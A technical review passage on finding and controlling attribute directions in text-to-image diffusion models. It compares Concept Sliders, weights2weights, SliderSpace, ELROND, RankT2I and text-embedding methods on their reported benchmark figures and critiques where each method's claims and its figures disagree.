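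### Why the slider starts late

The age slider's adaptor stays off for the first denoising steps while the original model sets the composition, including where the person stands, how large the head is and what is behind it. The adaptor then switches on, and the remaining steps add wrinkles or grey hair to that layout. Gandikota and colleagues took this idea from SDEdit, a method that edits a picture by adding some noise to it and denoising it again under new conditions.

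Timesteps count down from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0. The researchers tested 2,500 images, keeping the slider's strength fixed and varying the timestep at which it switched on. Switching it on earlier changed the attribute more, but also changed the rest of the picture more. They found the best balance when the slider switched on between timesteps 750 and 850. If it switches on at 750, the original model runs without it for the first quarter of the timesteps, or about five of the 20 steps that the demo uses for SDXL.

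The late start lets a user turn the slider further before the picture loses its structure, but it also weakens the edit at any given setting. It probably suits grey hair, which can appear late, better than posture, which would have to start changing while the composition is still forming.

### How precise are the sliders?

Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the original picture's attention maps, and with a method they built themselves. Theirs starts with the ordinary prompt and, after some steps, adds the noise prediction of a second prompt such as "old person". It uses the same late start as a slider but trains no weights. For each method, they measured how much the CLIP score with the desired attribute rose and how far the picture moved from the original:

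| Attribute | CLIP gain, Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP gain, added prompt | CLIP gain, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, added prompt | LPIPS, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.14 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Rusty | 7.67 | 6.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

For age, the slider raised the CLIP score more than three times as much as Prompt-to-Prompt did, while changing the picture less than half as much. For rust, the slider had no CLIP advantage, but it still changed the picture much less. For sky, it was hardly better than adding a prompt, which needs no training. The researchers write that their method consistently achieves higher CLIP scores, but their figures for rust contradict this.

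The figures cover one positive setting per slider. Turning a slider up usually raises both the CLIP gain and LPIPS, so a method can look strong on one measure just because of the setting. The results for age and hair are convincing because the slider was clearly ahead on both measures.

Some side effects are arguably part of what the prompt words mean. A slider for "delightful" weather sometimes brightened the sky and sometimes added festive decorations, and one for "fine dining" made the portions smaller. A user who wanted only better light would need different prompts or image pairs.

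### Hands and realism

Two of the sliders are meant to improve image quality rather than control a particular attribute. SDXL often drew hands with missing or extra fingers, so Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider towards "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands". They generated 150 pictures with the slider and 150 without it, using the same prompts and seeds. Most raters saw a problem with the hands in 62% of the pictures made without the slider (93) and 22% of those made with it (33). The training used only the model's own predictions, so SDXL must already have been able to draw better hands than it usually did.

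The second slider was meant to repair distorted objects and make pictures more realistic. Raters saw the original and adjusted pictures side by side, chose the more realistic one and explained their choice. The researchers report an 80.39% preference for the slider, which they describe in the main text as the share of pairs in which most raters preferred it and in the appendix as the share of raters who preferred it. They began with 300 pairs and kept 250 after removing answers with vague explanations. No whole number of pairs out of 250 or 300 gives exactly 80.39%, so the figure is more likely a share of individual answers.

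FID did not match the raters' preferences. It improved when the researchers turned the slider the wrong way and made the pictures more distorted, so tuning the slider by FID alone would have led to the setting that people liked less.

### Combining sliders

Several sliders can run at once because their weight changes simply add up:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha_1 B_1 A_1 + \alpha_2 B_2 A_2 + \dots$$

Slider files are small enough to share. *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts* (Sridhar, 2024) gives their size as roughly 9 megabytes or more each. A slider only fits models whose layers have the same shapes as those of the model it was trained on. The demo loads the same sliders into SDXL and its faster version, SDXL Turbo, but a model with a different architecture needs its own. *Text Slider* (Chiu, 2026) raises this limitation.

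Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders, whose training prompts together far exceed the 77 tokens that SDXL accepts in one prompt. They say image quality did not suffer, but support this only with example pictures. They did not measure whether the first slider still had its full effect once 49 others were active, or how much the person's identity had changed.

Small side effects can add up when sliders are combined, so their combined effect needs measuring. Suppose each slider also shifts some unrelated quantity, such as skin tone, by 0.1. If 50 sliders all shift it the same way, the total is 5. If the signs are random and the shifts are independent, the typical total is only about 0.7, because it grows with the square root of the number of sliders. Sliders for related attributes would tend to cause shifts in the same direction, so ten sliders for faces could interfere more than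 50 for unrelated attributes.

### Does low rank find the smallest subspace?

Gandikota and colleagues argue that low rank is essential to a slider's precision, because low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace". They tested this by training the age slider again without the low-rank constraint, and once more with low rank but without preservation prompts. They counted interference as the share of pictures in which the person's race or gender changed:

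| Version of the age slider | CLIP gain | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without low rank | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Without preservation prompts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The full method did best on every measure, so the low-rank constraint and the preservation prompts both helped. Removing the low-rank constraint altered the rest of the picture the most, nearly quadrupling LPIPS. Race or gender changed most often when the slider was low-rank but trained without the preservation prompts. This happened in 36% of pictures, almost twice as often as with a full-rank slider that had the prompts. A low rank alone therefore does not separate age from the attributes that the model associates with it.

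The preservation prompts also account for much of the slider's advantage over other methods. Prompt-to-Prompt changed race or gender in 33% of pictures and the added-prompt method did so in 38%, about the same as a slider trained without preservation prompts. The added-prompt method could use preservation prompts too, and a fair test of the trained weights would have compared them with that version.

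Gandikota and colleagues did not compare ranks, so the ablation does not show that the subspace is minimal. Showing that would require a slider of slightly lower rank to fail. A rank-1 age slider might work as well as a rank-4 one, or rank 16 might be better. Rank 4 also does not mean that age occupies four dimensions of the model, because each adapted matrix gets its own rank-4 change. SDXL's 70 self-attention layers alone contain 280 matrices, which leaves room for 1,120 independent directions.

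A more modest explanation is that a full-rank change has far more parameters, so it can fit accidental features of the training latents and disturb more of the picture. If so, any limit on the change might help, including a penalty on its size like the one in TIME. To test whether rank itself matters, a researcher could scale a full-rank change down to the size of the low-rank one, or train at full rank and then keep only the four strongest directions. Kumari and colleagues got worse results with Custom Diffusion when they imposed a low rank during training, but they were teaching the model new subjects, which may need more directions than an attribute it can already generate.

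Another test would be to train two age sliders from different random starts. If age had one minimal subspace in a layer, the two sliders' subspaces there should be nearly the same. Two unrelated 4-dimensional subspaces of a 1,280-dimensional space overlap by only about 0.3% on average, so even moderate agreement would stand out. Gandikota and colleagues report no such comparison. If both sliders worked but their subspaces differed, low rank would still be a useful constraint, but it would not have identified a single subspace for age.

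### Which layers carry the adaptor?

The paper and its appendix don't specify the rank or the layers, but the code does. baulab's demo has two training settings. One puts adaptors only on the cross-attention layers, and the other, which the demo labels the official implementation, puts them on "all layers except cross attn". The released age slider loads with the second setting, at rank 4. That setting covers only the self-attention layers and the convolutional blocks, because this code doesn't put adaptors on the feed-forward layers either. The demo defaults to cross-attention for new sliders, so a user's own age slider may change entirely different weights from the released one.

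The released slider can therefore make a person older without changing any cross-attention key or value matrices. This is direct evidence that an attribute can be controlled from outside cross-attention. It also adds age to the attributes covered by the evidence on layers.

Cross-attention still matters. The prompt "person" enters through those layers when the model generates a picture, and the difference between "old person" and "young person" reached the frozen model the same way during training. The adaptor learned to produce that difference by changing the image features. Later cross-attention layers compute their queries from the changed features, so the same words affect the picture differently.

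A practical reason to put adaptors outside cross-attention is that their effect can then depend on the image. For a given prompt, a change to $W_K$ or $W_V$ shifts the keys or values by the same amount whatever the image looks like, whereas a change to a convolution can affect a face and a wall differently. The case for this placement is stronger when training uses image pairs with an empty prompt, because the key and value matrices could then learn only how to change the empty prompt's vectors, and that change might not carry over to "a photo of a doctor".

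LocoGen removed a painter's style by changing the text that a few cross-attention layers receive, while the released slider changes age through most of the other layers. These results don't show which location is better, because they involve different attributes and different kinds of intervention. Researchers could partly answer this by using the code to train the same age slider in both settings, with the same rank and prompts, and comparing how much race, gender and the background change for an equal gain in age. Gandikota and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

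## Can directions be found without naming the attribute first?

An age slider starts from the words "old" and "young", so somebody has to think of the attribute before training. Other methods instead collect many pictures, or many fine-tuned models, and find the main ways the pictures or models differ.

Several methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA needs no labels, but a principal component need not match a single attribute. Suppose each point describes a face by two numbers, age and beard, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. The first component is then proportional to (1, 1), which makes a face older and more bearded. The second is proportional to (1, −1), which makes it older and less bearded, so neither component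 changes age alone.

### A space of 65,000 models

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, applied PCA to the weights of fine-tuned models. Their method, weights2weights, works as follows:

1. Take a face from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "male", and generate ten pictures of the same person.
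2. Fine-tune a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the ten pictures, using rank-1 adaptors on the query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. The model can now draw that person in new scenes.
3. Write the adaptors' roughly 100,000 numbers as one long vector, and repeat for about 65,000 faces.
4. Run PCA on the vectors and keep the first 1,000 components.
5. For each attribute, fit a linear classifier that predicts the CelebA label from a model's position in this smaller space.

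The classifier gives a direction $n$ in weight space. Moving a model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \alpha n$ changes the person in every image the model generates.

The classifiers are necessary because the components mix attributes. The first changed age, hair colour and hairstyle together, and the second changed gender and complexion. In the toy case, subtracting the average young face from the average old one gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.5), which still adds some beard. A least-squares classifier, the kind Dravid and colleagues used, accounts for the correlation and gives (1, 0), provided the label depends only on age. So weights2weights finds the space without labels, but someone must name the attributes before it can edit them.

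The researchers compared these edits with text-based Concept Sliders on people the method had not seen. They measured identity by comparing faces before and after the edit with a face-recognition network:

| Attribute | Identity, slider | Identity, weights2weights | LPIPS, slider | LPIPS, weights2weights | CLIP gain, slider | CLIP gain, weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 3.50 | 4.13 |
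| Chubby | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

For "chubby", weights2weights and the sliders changed the attribute about equally, but weights2weights kept the person more recognisable. In a study, 25 raters preferred its edits to the sliders' 71.6% of the time, and to edits made by changing the prompt 87.2% of the time. However, Dravid and colleagues tested each edit at one fixed strength, derived from the spread of their own trained models. Some of the sliders' results looked like caricatures, and a lower strength might have helped.

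As Dravid and colleagues added models to the collection, the directions for attributes that often occur together, such as "young" and "bald", overlapped less. With only 100 components, the direction for "goatee" relied on skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change eye colour or clothes.

An attribute may need only one direction, but a person's identity needs many more. To build a model of a new person from one photograph, the researchers searched for the best combination of 10,000 components. Pictures from the resulting models scored 0.64 for identity, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning on one photograph and 0.69 for fine-tuning on several pictures. With 1,000 components, the identity was not consistent. Although each adaptor has rank 1, the differences between people span thousands of dimensions of the weight space.

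Dravid and colleagues also built spaces from models of 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car. In their example pictures, one direction makes a small golden retriever bigger and another turns a red van into a sports car. They give no measurements for these tests. A set of 120 models has at most 119 principal components, and a linear classifier using all of them can fit almost any labelling of the 120 models. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence that a direction has a meaning.

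### Directions from the pictures of one prompt

In SliderSpace, Gandikota and five co-authors replaced the thousands of models with one model and one prompt, such as "picture of a monster":

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from different seeds. At each denoising step, compute the finished picture that the current noise prediction implies.
2. Turn these pictures into CLIP vectors and run PCA on them.
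3. For each principal component $v_i$, train an adaptor in the cross-attention layers with the loss

$$L_i = 1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the picture's CLIP vector with the adaptor minus its CLIP vector without it. The loss is zero when the adaptor moves the picture exactly along $v_i$, however far. The targets are perpendicular to one another, which discourages duplicate sliders but doesn't stop one slider from mixing age with beards.

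Finding 64 directions in SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL that needs only four denoising steps, took less than two hours on one A100 graphics processor. With a fixed training budget, rank-1 adaptors gave better results than higher-rank ones. A useful direction may not need rank 4, which the age slider used, although a small budget also favours small adaptors.

Fast models such as SDXL-DMD tend to draw similar pictures for the same prompt, a problem called mode collapse. To restore variety, Gandikota's team switched on three random sliders out of 32 for each picture. The pictures became more varied according to DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people, while their CLIP scores stayed similar. Raters also compared grids of pictures:

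| SliderSpace compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with help from a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

A general set of 64 sliders improved SDXL-DMD's FID on captions of ordinary scenes from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72. The training and test prompts came from the same set of captions, so the gain could be smaller on new kinds of prompt. Random weight changes of equal size could add variety without corresponding to any attribute, so comparing the sliders with them would help explain the gain.

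For art, the team split "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. They compared the results with a reference set of pictures generated using the names of 4,388 artists that users had found SDXL could imitate. Measured by FID, pictures made with random combinations of the sliders were closer to this set than pictures made with 64 Concept Sliders trained on prompts from a language model. Ten SliderSpace directions were enough to match the 64 Concept Sliders, and the benefit levelled off at about 40. Raters found the SliderSpace pictures more useful than pictures made with real artists' names in 63% of comparisons and more diverse in 54%. The sliders therefore cover a range of styles similar to that of the named artists, but the team acknowledges that a single slider may not correspond to any artist.

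### How much of SliderSpace comes from CLIP?

The pictures come from the generator, so a variation it never produces cannot become a principal component. But CLIP determines which differences between pictures count as large. If CLIP barely distinguishes two styles of brushwork, SliderSpace will probably miss the difference, even if the generator draws both well.

Gandikota's team tested this by replacing CLIP with other representations. When the team applied the method directly to the generator's own output, the sliders changed colours, textures and shapes more than meaning. DINO-v2, another image-recognition network, gave about the same diversity and prompt match as CLIP, though each did better on some concepts. With FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the prompt "person" produced sliders for age and facial appearance. In example pictures, these also worked on police officers, athletes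 and dogs. The directions describe the generator's variation as represented by another network, so changing that network can change the sliders.

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *ELROND* that CLIP organises images differently from the generator. They moved SDXL's text embedding in equal steps between two prompts, such as "person" and "old person", and located the resulting images in CLIP's embedding space. Across 700 such paths, the straight-line distance from the first image to the last was only 17% of the distance travelled, and consecutive steps tended to point in partly opposite directions (average cosine −0.47).

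The negative cosine suggests jitter more than a smooth curve. If each picture's CLIP vector were random noise around a fixed point, the cosine between successive steps would average about −0.5. Smaller steps would also make a jittery path longer, so it would appear less straight. The experiment shows that CLIP is a poor guide to very small changes, but it provides less evidence about the large differences that determine SliderSpace's first components.

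### Directions from the generator's own gradients

ELROND avoids the outside network. Skierś and colleagues generate 10,000 pictures from a prompt such as "A picture of a cat" and repeatedly pick two of them, $i$ and $j$. They add noise to picture $i$, let the model estimate the clean picture, and compute how the vector for "cat" would have to change to bring this estimate closer to picture $j$. With $f$ for the estimate and $e$ for the token's vector, the gradient is

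$$g_{ij} = \nabla_e \lVert f - z_0^{(j)} \rVert^2 = 2J^\top\big(f - z_0^{(j)}\big)$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of how much each number in the estimate changes with each number in $e$. Multiplying by $J^\top$ discards differences that the token cannot affect. Suppose two pictures differ by 3 in fur length and by 5 in the position of a tree, and the vector for "cat" has a single number, which changes fur length one for one and does not affect the tree. Then $J^\top = (1, 0)$, and multiplying it by the difference $(3, 5)$ gives 3, with no contribution from the tree.

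The researchers collect 10,000 gradients, then run PCA or train a sparse autoencoder on them. To use a direction $d$, they replace the token's vector $e$ with $e + \lambda d$, without training an adaptor. They collect the gradients at the highest noise level, where the noisy input retains almost no trace of picture $i$. Each gradient therefore mostly reflects how picture $j$ differs from the model's average picture for the prompt, not from picture $i$.

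Skierś and colleagues first tested ELROND where they knew the answer, on a small model they had trained to draw squares that varied in three respects, triangles that varied in four and circles that varied in six. ELROND estimated three, four and eight dimensions respectively, and its subspaces covered 94% to 97% of the correct ones. Moving along the two extra dimensions for circles changed the pictures six to nine times as much as moving along random directions, so they were not just noise. The small model had apparently learned to respond to inputs that should have had no effect.

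They then compared the discovered directions with random ones on a large model. For cats, moving the token's vector along a discovered direction changed the picture by 0.230 on DreamSim, compared with 0.068 for moving it the same distance in a random direction. The ratio was about three to one for all five concepts they tested. This is good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to changes within the subspace, though it doesn't show that each direction in it has a meaning. Some directions had no visible effect, and others produced only chaotic textures.

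ELROND also restored more of SDXL's variety to SDXL-DMD than SliderSpace did. The table gives the FID between SDXL's pictures and those of SDXL-DMD with each method:

| Concept | No directions | SliderSpace | ELROND with PCA | ELROND with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.55 | 31.80 | 26.57 | 26.35 |
| Cat | 38.79 | 21.69 | 23.60 | 19.94 |
| Dog | 50.25 | 38.25 | 32.95 | 25.13 |
| Monster | 103.95 | 136.89 | 107.46 | 99.63 |
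| Person | 86.94 | 41.52 | 47.35 | 38.90 |

With the autoencoder, ELROND was best for every concept. With PCA, it was worse than SliderSpace for cats and people, so part of the advantage comes from the autoencoder rather than from avoiding CLIP. The comparison also depends on the strength $\lambda$, because a higher value makes images more varied but less faithful to the prompt.

### Low rank at a single point

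ELROND's Jacobian describes how the estimate responds to a token's vector, while another Jacobian describes how the estimate responds to the noisy picture. If this second Jacobian has low rank, only a few independent changes to the noisy picture affect the estimate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, provide a theory in which this happens. They model pictures as a mixture of groups, each with a Gaussian distribution on its own low-dimensional subspace. For one group with mean zero, the best estimate of the clean picture is

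$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{a_t}\,U D_t U^\top z_t, \qquad D_{t,i} = \frac{a_t^2\lambda_i}{b_t^2 + a_t^2\lambda_i}$$

The columns of $U$ are the group's directions, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. The Jacobian is $U D_t U^\top / a_t$, so its rank is the number of columns of $U$, regardless of how many numbers represent the image.

The number of directions that matter also depends on the denoising step, because fine details become visible only after most of the noise has gone. Suppose three directions have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, and $a_t = 1$. When the noise variance $b_t^2$ is 10, the entries of $D_t$ are 0.91, 0.09 and 0.001, so one direction dominates. When $b_t^2$ is 0.1, the entries are 0.999, 0.91 and 0.09, so two directions matter.

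In diffusion models trained on real pictures, Wang and colleagues found that the Jacobian's leading singular vectors can control attributes such as gender, hairstyle and colour. This supports the idea of a small local subspace that can be found without labels or an outside network. However, the exact low rank follows from assumptions that fit real pictures only roughly. On a set of faces, pictures from the mixture differed from a U-Net's by 35.78 on average, only slightly less than the 36.75 for a single full-rank Gaussian. The mixture's pictures also lacked fine detail.

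A local subspace can also differ from one point to another. Each group in the mixture has its own $U$, so a direction that changes hair in one picture may do nothing useful in another. Similarly, at any point on a circle there is only one direction to move along, but the directions at different points together span the plane. A low-rank Jacobian at one step therefore doesn't imply that all faces, let alone all concepts, share a few fixed directions.

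### Letting a language model suggest the names

Unnamed directions can be hard to use. NoiseCLR, a 2024 method by Dalva and Yanardag, learns directions as text embeddings from a collection of images. In *RankT2I*, Allada and Yanardag (2026) say that NoiseCLR's directions are hard to interpret because their effects depend on how strongly and at which denoising steps the user applies them. In their example, the first three directions for faces all appeared to add a green tie.

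RankT2I goes back to names, but the user doesn't have to supply them. A vision-language model suggests hundreds of possible edits for a domain such as dresses, and an image-editing model applies each one to a few pictures. RankT2I then selects a set $S$ from the candidates $T$ by maximising

$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in S}\big(\alpha R_i + \beta E_i\big) + \lambda\sum_{j \in T}\max_{i \in S} s(i, j)$$

$R_i$ measures how well the edited pictures match the phrase. $E_i$ is the improvement in that match multiplied by the similarity between the edited and original pictures. The last term rewards a set that contains a phrase similar to each candidate $j$. The similarity $s$ is computed between CLIP's vectors for two phrases.

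The algorithm adds one phrase at a time, choosing the most valuable remaining phrase at each step. Suppose it has already chosen "red", which has a similarity of 0.9 to "crimson" and 0.2 to "long sleeves". With $\lambda = 1$, "crimson" would add 0.1 to the last term and "long sleeves" would add 0.8. The algorithm can therefore choose "long sleeves" even if "crimson" has a somewhat better score for match and editability.

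With Stable Diffusion, RankT2I took 43 minutes to find 100 edits, compared with about six and a half hours for SliderSpace and more than 18 for NoiseCLR. Allada and Yanardag used a vision-language model to check whether the pictures showed the stated edit, and RankT2I scored 0.82, NoiseCLR 0.55 and SliderSpace 0.52. This test favours RankT2I, because its descriptions were the instructions that produced the edits, while GPT-5 described the other methods' edits afterwards.

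The ranking may add less than the initial list of words. Grouping a list of phrases into clusters and picking one from each produced pictures about as varied as RankT2I's (average similarity of 0.843 against 0.844). The score for showing the stated edit was 0.76 with this method and 0.80 with RankT2I. RankT2I is useful for learning which requests an editor can carry out, but it cannot discover a variation missing from the language model's output.

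### Do two runs find the same directions?

The four main methods differ in what they need and in when the names come in:

| Method | Starting material | Labels or outside models | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights2weights | About 65,000 fine-tuned models | CelebA labels for faces | Before, from the labels |
| SliderSpace | About 5,000 pictures from one prompt | CLIP or another image encoder | Afterwards, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person |
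| ELROND | 10,000 pictures and 10,000 gradients | None to find the directions | Afterwards, from a person |
| RankT2I | Hundreds of phrases and a few pictures | A vision-language model, CLIP and an image editor | Before, from the vision-language model |

Names given to directions after they are found can be wrong. Claude labeled one SliderSpace direction "Black Lab Technician", but Gandikota's team could not tell whether the pictures showed a technician or a scientist.

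If the directions are properties of the generator, a second run should find them again. Skierś and colleagues tested this by generating two separate sets of 5,000 pictures and computing 25,000 gradients from each. Over ten pairs of sets, one set's PCA subspace covered 93% of the other's on average. ELROND kept 65 to 95 components per concept in a 2,048-dimensional space, so two random subspaces of that size would overlap by only 3% to 5%.

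The subspaces agree strongly, but the individual directions within them may still differ. Suppose pictures vary equally and independently in age and hair length. One run of PCA could return (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are age and hair length. Another could return (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which both mix the two. The subspaces would overlap by 100%, but the user would get different sliders. Autoencoders do not obviously solve this, given the earlier findings that similar training data can produce entirely different dictionaries.

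Neither Dravid and colleagues nor Gandikota's team reports a repeat run. For SliderSpace, the first check would take little compute because it requires no adaptor training. Someone could generate two sets of 5,000 pictures, run PCA on the CLIP vectors of each, and measure the cosine between matching components. Components with clearly different variances should match well, but those with nearly equal variances could rotate into one another, which would make their sliders one arbitrary choice among many.

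## Do directions in weights control an attribute better than directions in text embeddings or activations?

ELROND changes an attribute by moving a word's text vector, while Concept Sliders and SliderSpace train changes to the model's weights. Other methods change activations or the noise predictions. For a single word, these can amount to the same edit, so the methods don't necessarily imply different locations for an attribute.

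### When a text direction equals a weight change

Let $c$ be the text vector for "person" and $d$ a direction that adds age. A key or value matrix $W$ is linear, so

$$W(c + d) = Wc + Wd$$

A second option is to leave the text unchanged and add the rank-one change $\Delta W = (Wd)\,u^\top$ to the matrix. The output for "person" becomes $Wc + (u^\top c)\,Wd$, which matches the text edit whenever $u^\top c = 1$. A third option is to add $Wd$ directly to the token's key or value, which changes an activation. For this word, all three edits then produce the same key or value, and they still agree after multiplying $d$ by any strength $\alpha$.

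They differ for other words. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix, $d = (0, 1)$ and $u = (1, 0)$:

| Token | Original output | $d$ added to "person" only | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "Man" (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) |
| "Car" (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 1.3) |

The weight change carries over to related words, which is useful if the prompt says "man", but it also ages the car a little. Somebody has to choose which tokens a text direction changes, but the other tokens stay as they are, so it can age only the woman in "a woman standing next to a man". A change to the key and value matrices would age both people, because the text vectors for "woman" and "man" are similar.

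Changes to the key and value matrices are also more flexible, because they can differ between the 32 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas the same $d$ is added to the input of all 32. TIME doesn't use this flexibility. It moves the output for "roses" from $Wc$ toward $Wc^*$ by the same fraction in every matrix. For one source vector, adding that fraction of $c^* - c$ to the text embedding would have exactly the same effect.

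The equivalence holds only for matrices applied to the text vectors, and only if those vectors stay fixed during generation, as they do in a U-Net. The released age slider changes self-attention and convolution weights. The effect of these changes depends on the image, so no fixed text direction can reproduce the slider's effect exactly.

If a text direction works for a word, a suitable edit of the keys and values must work too, so success with either edit does not show that the attribute is located in the text embedding or in the key and value matrices. One method may beat another because of how it found the direction, which tokens it changed or how strongly it applied the change.

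### Directions in the text embedding

In *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024) first checked whether a diffusion model responds sensibly to text vectors that no prompt produces. They took a captioned picture and trained a shift to the caption's embedding to help the frozen model reconstruct the picture from noise. Moving from the original embedding to the shifted one gradually changed the generated picture towards the target. For large changes, though, they saw "phase changes", where the picture changed a lot over a short part of the path.

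Applying the trained shift to only one token, such as "car", changed mostly just the car. A shift learned for "woman" also worked on "man" in another prompt. It changed the man's lips, eyebrows and hair in a similar way without turning him into a woman.

To get a direction for age, Baumann and colleagues encode "a young person" and "an old person", subtract one vector for "person" from the other, and average over many such pairs. This works because CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so the vector for "person" already carries some of the meaning of "old". It doesn't work for attributes that come after the noun, as in "a person wearing glasses". The directions also have side effects, such as when one for a vehicle's price sometimes changed which way the car faced. The researchers therefore also train directions using the diffusion model, which is more reliable but takes much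 longer.

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, use the attribute words themselves instead of the noun:

1. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute. The pairs have to be balanced, because contrasting young women with old men gives a direction that also changes gender.
2. The text encoder processes the prompts. The method averages the vectors for words such as "old", subtracts the average for words such as "young", and scales the result to length 1.
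3. A language model chooses which tokens of the user's prompt to shift. To change a smile, this would be "man" in "a man" but "sad" in "a sad man".
4. A search generates pictures at several strengths and measures how different neighbouring pictures look. It then moves or adds strengths until the steps look roughly equal.

The first two steps take about 69 seconds per attribute, and the user can store the result. The last two take about 29 seconds for every new prompt, because the search generates about 14 pictures.

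The result depends heavily on which tokens are shifted. Ekin and Gandelsman tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion transformer, and measured success by the increase in a vision-language model's score for the presence of the attribute. The increase was 0.15 when they shifted only the first token, 0.38 when they shifted the chosen tokens and 0.44 when they shifted all tokens. The pictures also differed more from the originals, with DreamSim distances of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34. Shifting all tokens therefore strengthened the attribute only slightly more than shifting the chosen ones, but changed the picture much more.

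In Prompt Sliders, Sridhar and Vasconcelos train only the vector of a new word. The vector takes up 3 kilobytes, compared with about 9 megabytes for an adaptor, and works in any model with the same text encoder. They report that generating pictures is 30% faster than with adaptors, because there is no adaptor to load and unload. The encoder mixes the new word's vector with the other words, so the simple algebra above no longer describes its effect.

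### An adaptor in the text encoder

Text Slider, by Chiu and two colleagues, puts the low-rank adaptor in the text encoder. Let $\tau(c)$ be the frozen encoder's output for "person". The training target is

$$\tau^* = \tau(c) + \sum_p \big(\tau(c_+, p) - \tau(c_-, p)\big)$$

with "old" and "young" as $c_+$ and $c_-$, and with each $p$ a term to preserve, such as "female". This is the target of Concept Sliders with text embeddings in place of noise predictions. Training adjusts the adaptor until the encoder's output for "person" is close to $\tau^*$. Because the diffusion model never runs during training, a slider took about 9 minutes, compared with 54 for a Concept Slider on SDXL and more than seven hours for a trained direction of the kind Baumann and colleagues use.

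Chiu's team compared the three methods on 1,000 pictures per attribute. The table gives the gain in CLIP score, with LPIPS in brackets:

| Model and attribute | Concept Sliders (image network's weights) | Baumann and colleagues (text vectors) | Text Slider (encoder's weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, age | 2.01 (0.052) | 2.67 (0.057) | 2.90 (0.072) |
| SDXL, smile | 0.90 (0.021) | 2.66 (0.024) | 3.83 (0.035) |
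| SDXL, curly hair | 0.32 (0.022) | 0.42 (0.014) | 1.29 (0.022) |
| SDXL, chubby | 0.39 (0.022) | 0.87 (0.031) | 1.29 (0.029) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, age | 2.02 (0.080) | 1.47 (0.035) | 1.29 (0.066) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, smile | 2.44 (0.069) | 0.92 (0.009) | 5.23 (0.053) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, curly hair | 2.13 (0.114) | 0.07 (0.012) | 0.16 (0.044) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, chubby | 0.46 (0.051) | 0.16 (0.028) | 0.63 (0.051) |

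On SDXL, the text vectors and Text Slider both had larger gains than Concept Sliders for every attribute. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Concept Sliders had larger gains than the text vectors for every attribute and larger gains than Text Slider for two. Each figure comes from a single strength, so many of the comparisons are unclear. For age on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, Concept Sliders gained more than the text vectors but also changed the picture more than twice as much. Others are clearer, such as curly hair on SDXL, where Text Slider gained four times as much as Concept Sliders with the same LPIPS.

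In a survey of 59 people, Text Slider received the best ratings for effectiveness and smoothness. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, people rated Concept Sliders higher for preserving the rest of the picture (3.98 versus 3.54 out of 5), although Chiu's team writes that Text Slider won on all criteria.

The team also compared adaptors of different rank, which Gandikota and colleagues had not done for Concept Sliders. For age, the highest usable strength was 0.4 at rank 4, 0.2 at rank 8 and 0.1 at rank 16. The team concludes that a low rank is more stable. But the highest usable strength halves each time the rank doubles, so higher-rank adaptors may seem less stable only because they make a larger change per unit of strength. Dividing the strength by the rank, as Hu and colleagues did, might remove much of the difference.

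Finally, they tried adding $\tau(c_+) - \tau(c_-)$ directly to the prompt's embedding, without any training. This also worked, but the edits were weaker over the same range of strengths. A larger strength might make up for that, since strengths aren't comparable between the two methods. They also count the extra runs of the text encoder as a disadvantage, but the difference between "old person" and "young person" needs computing only once because it doesn't depend on the user's prompt.

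### Combining noise predictions

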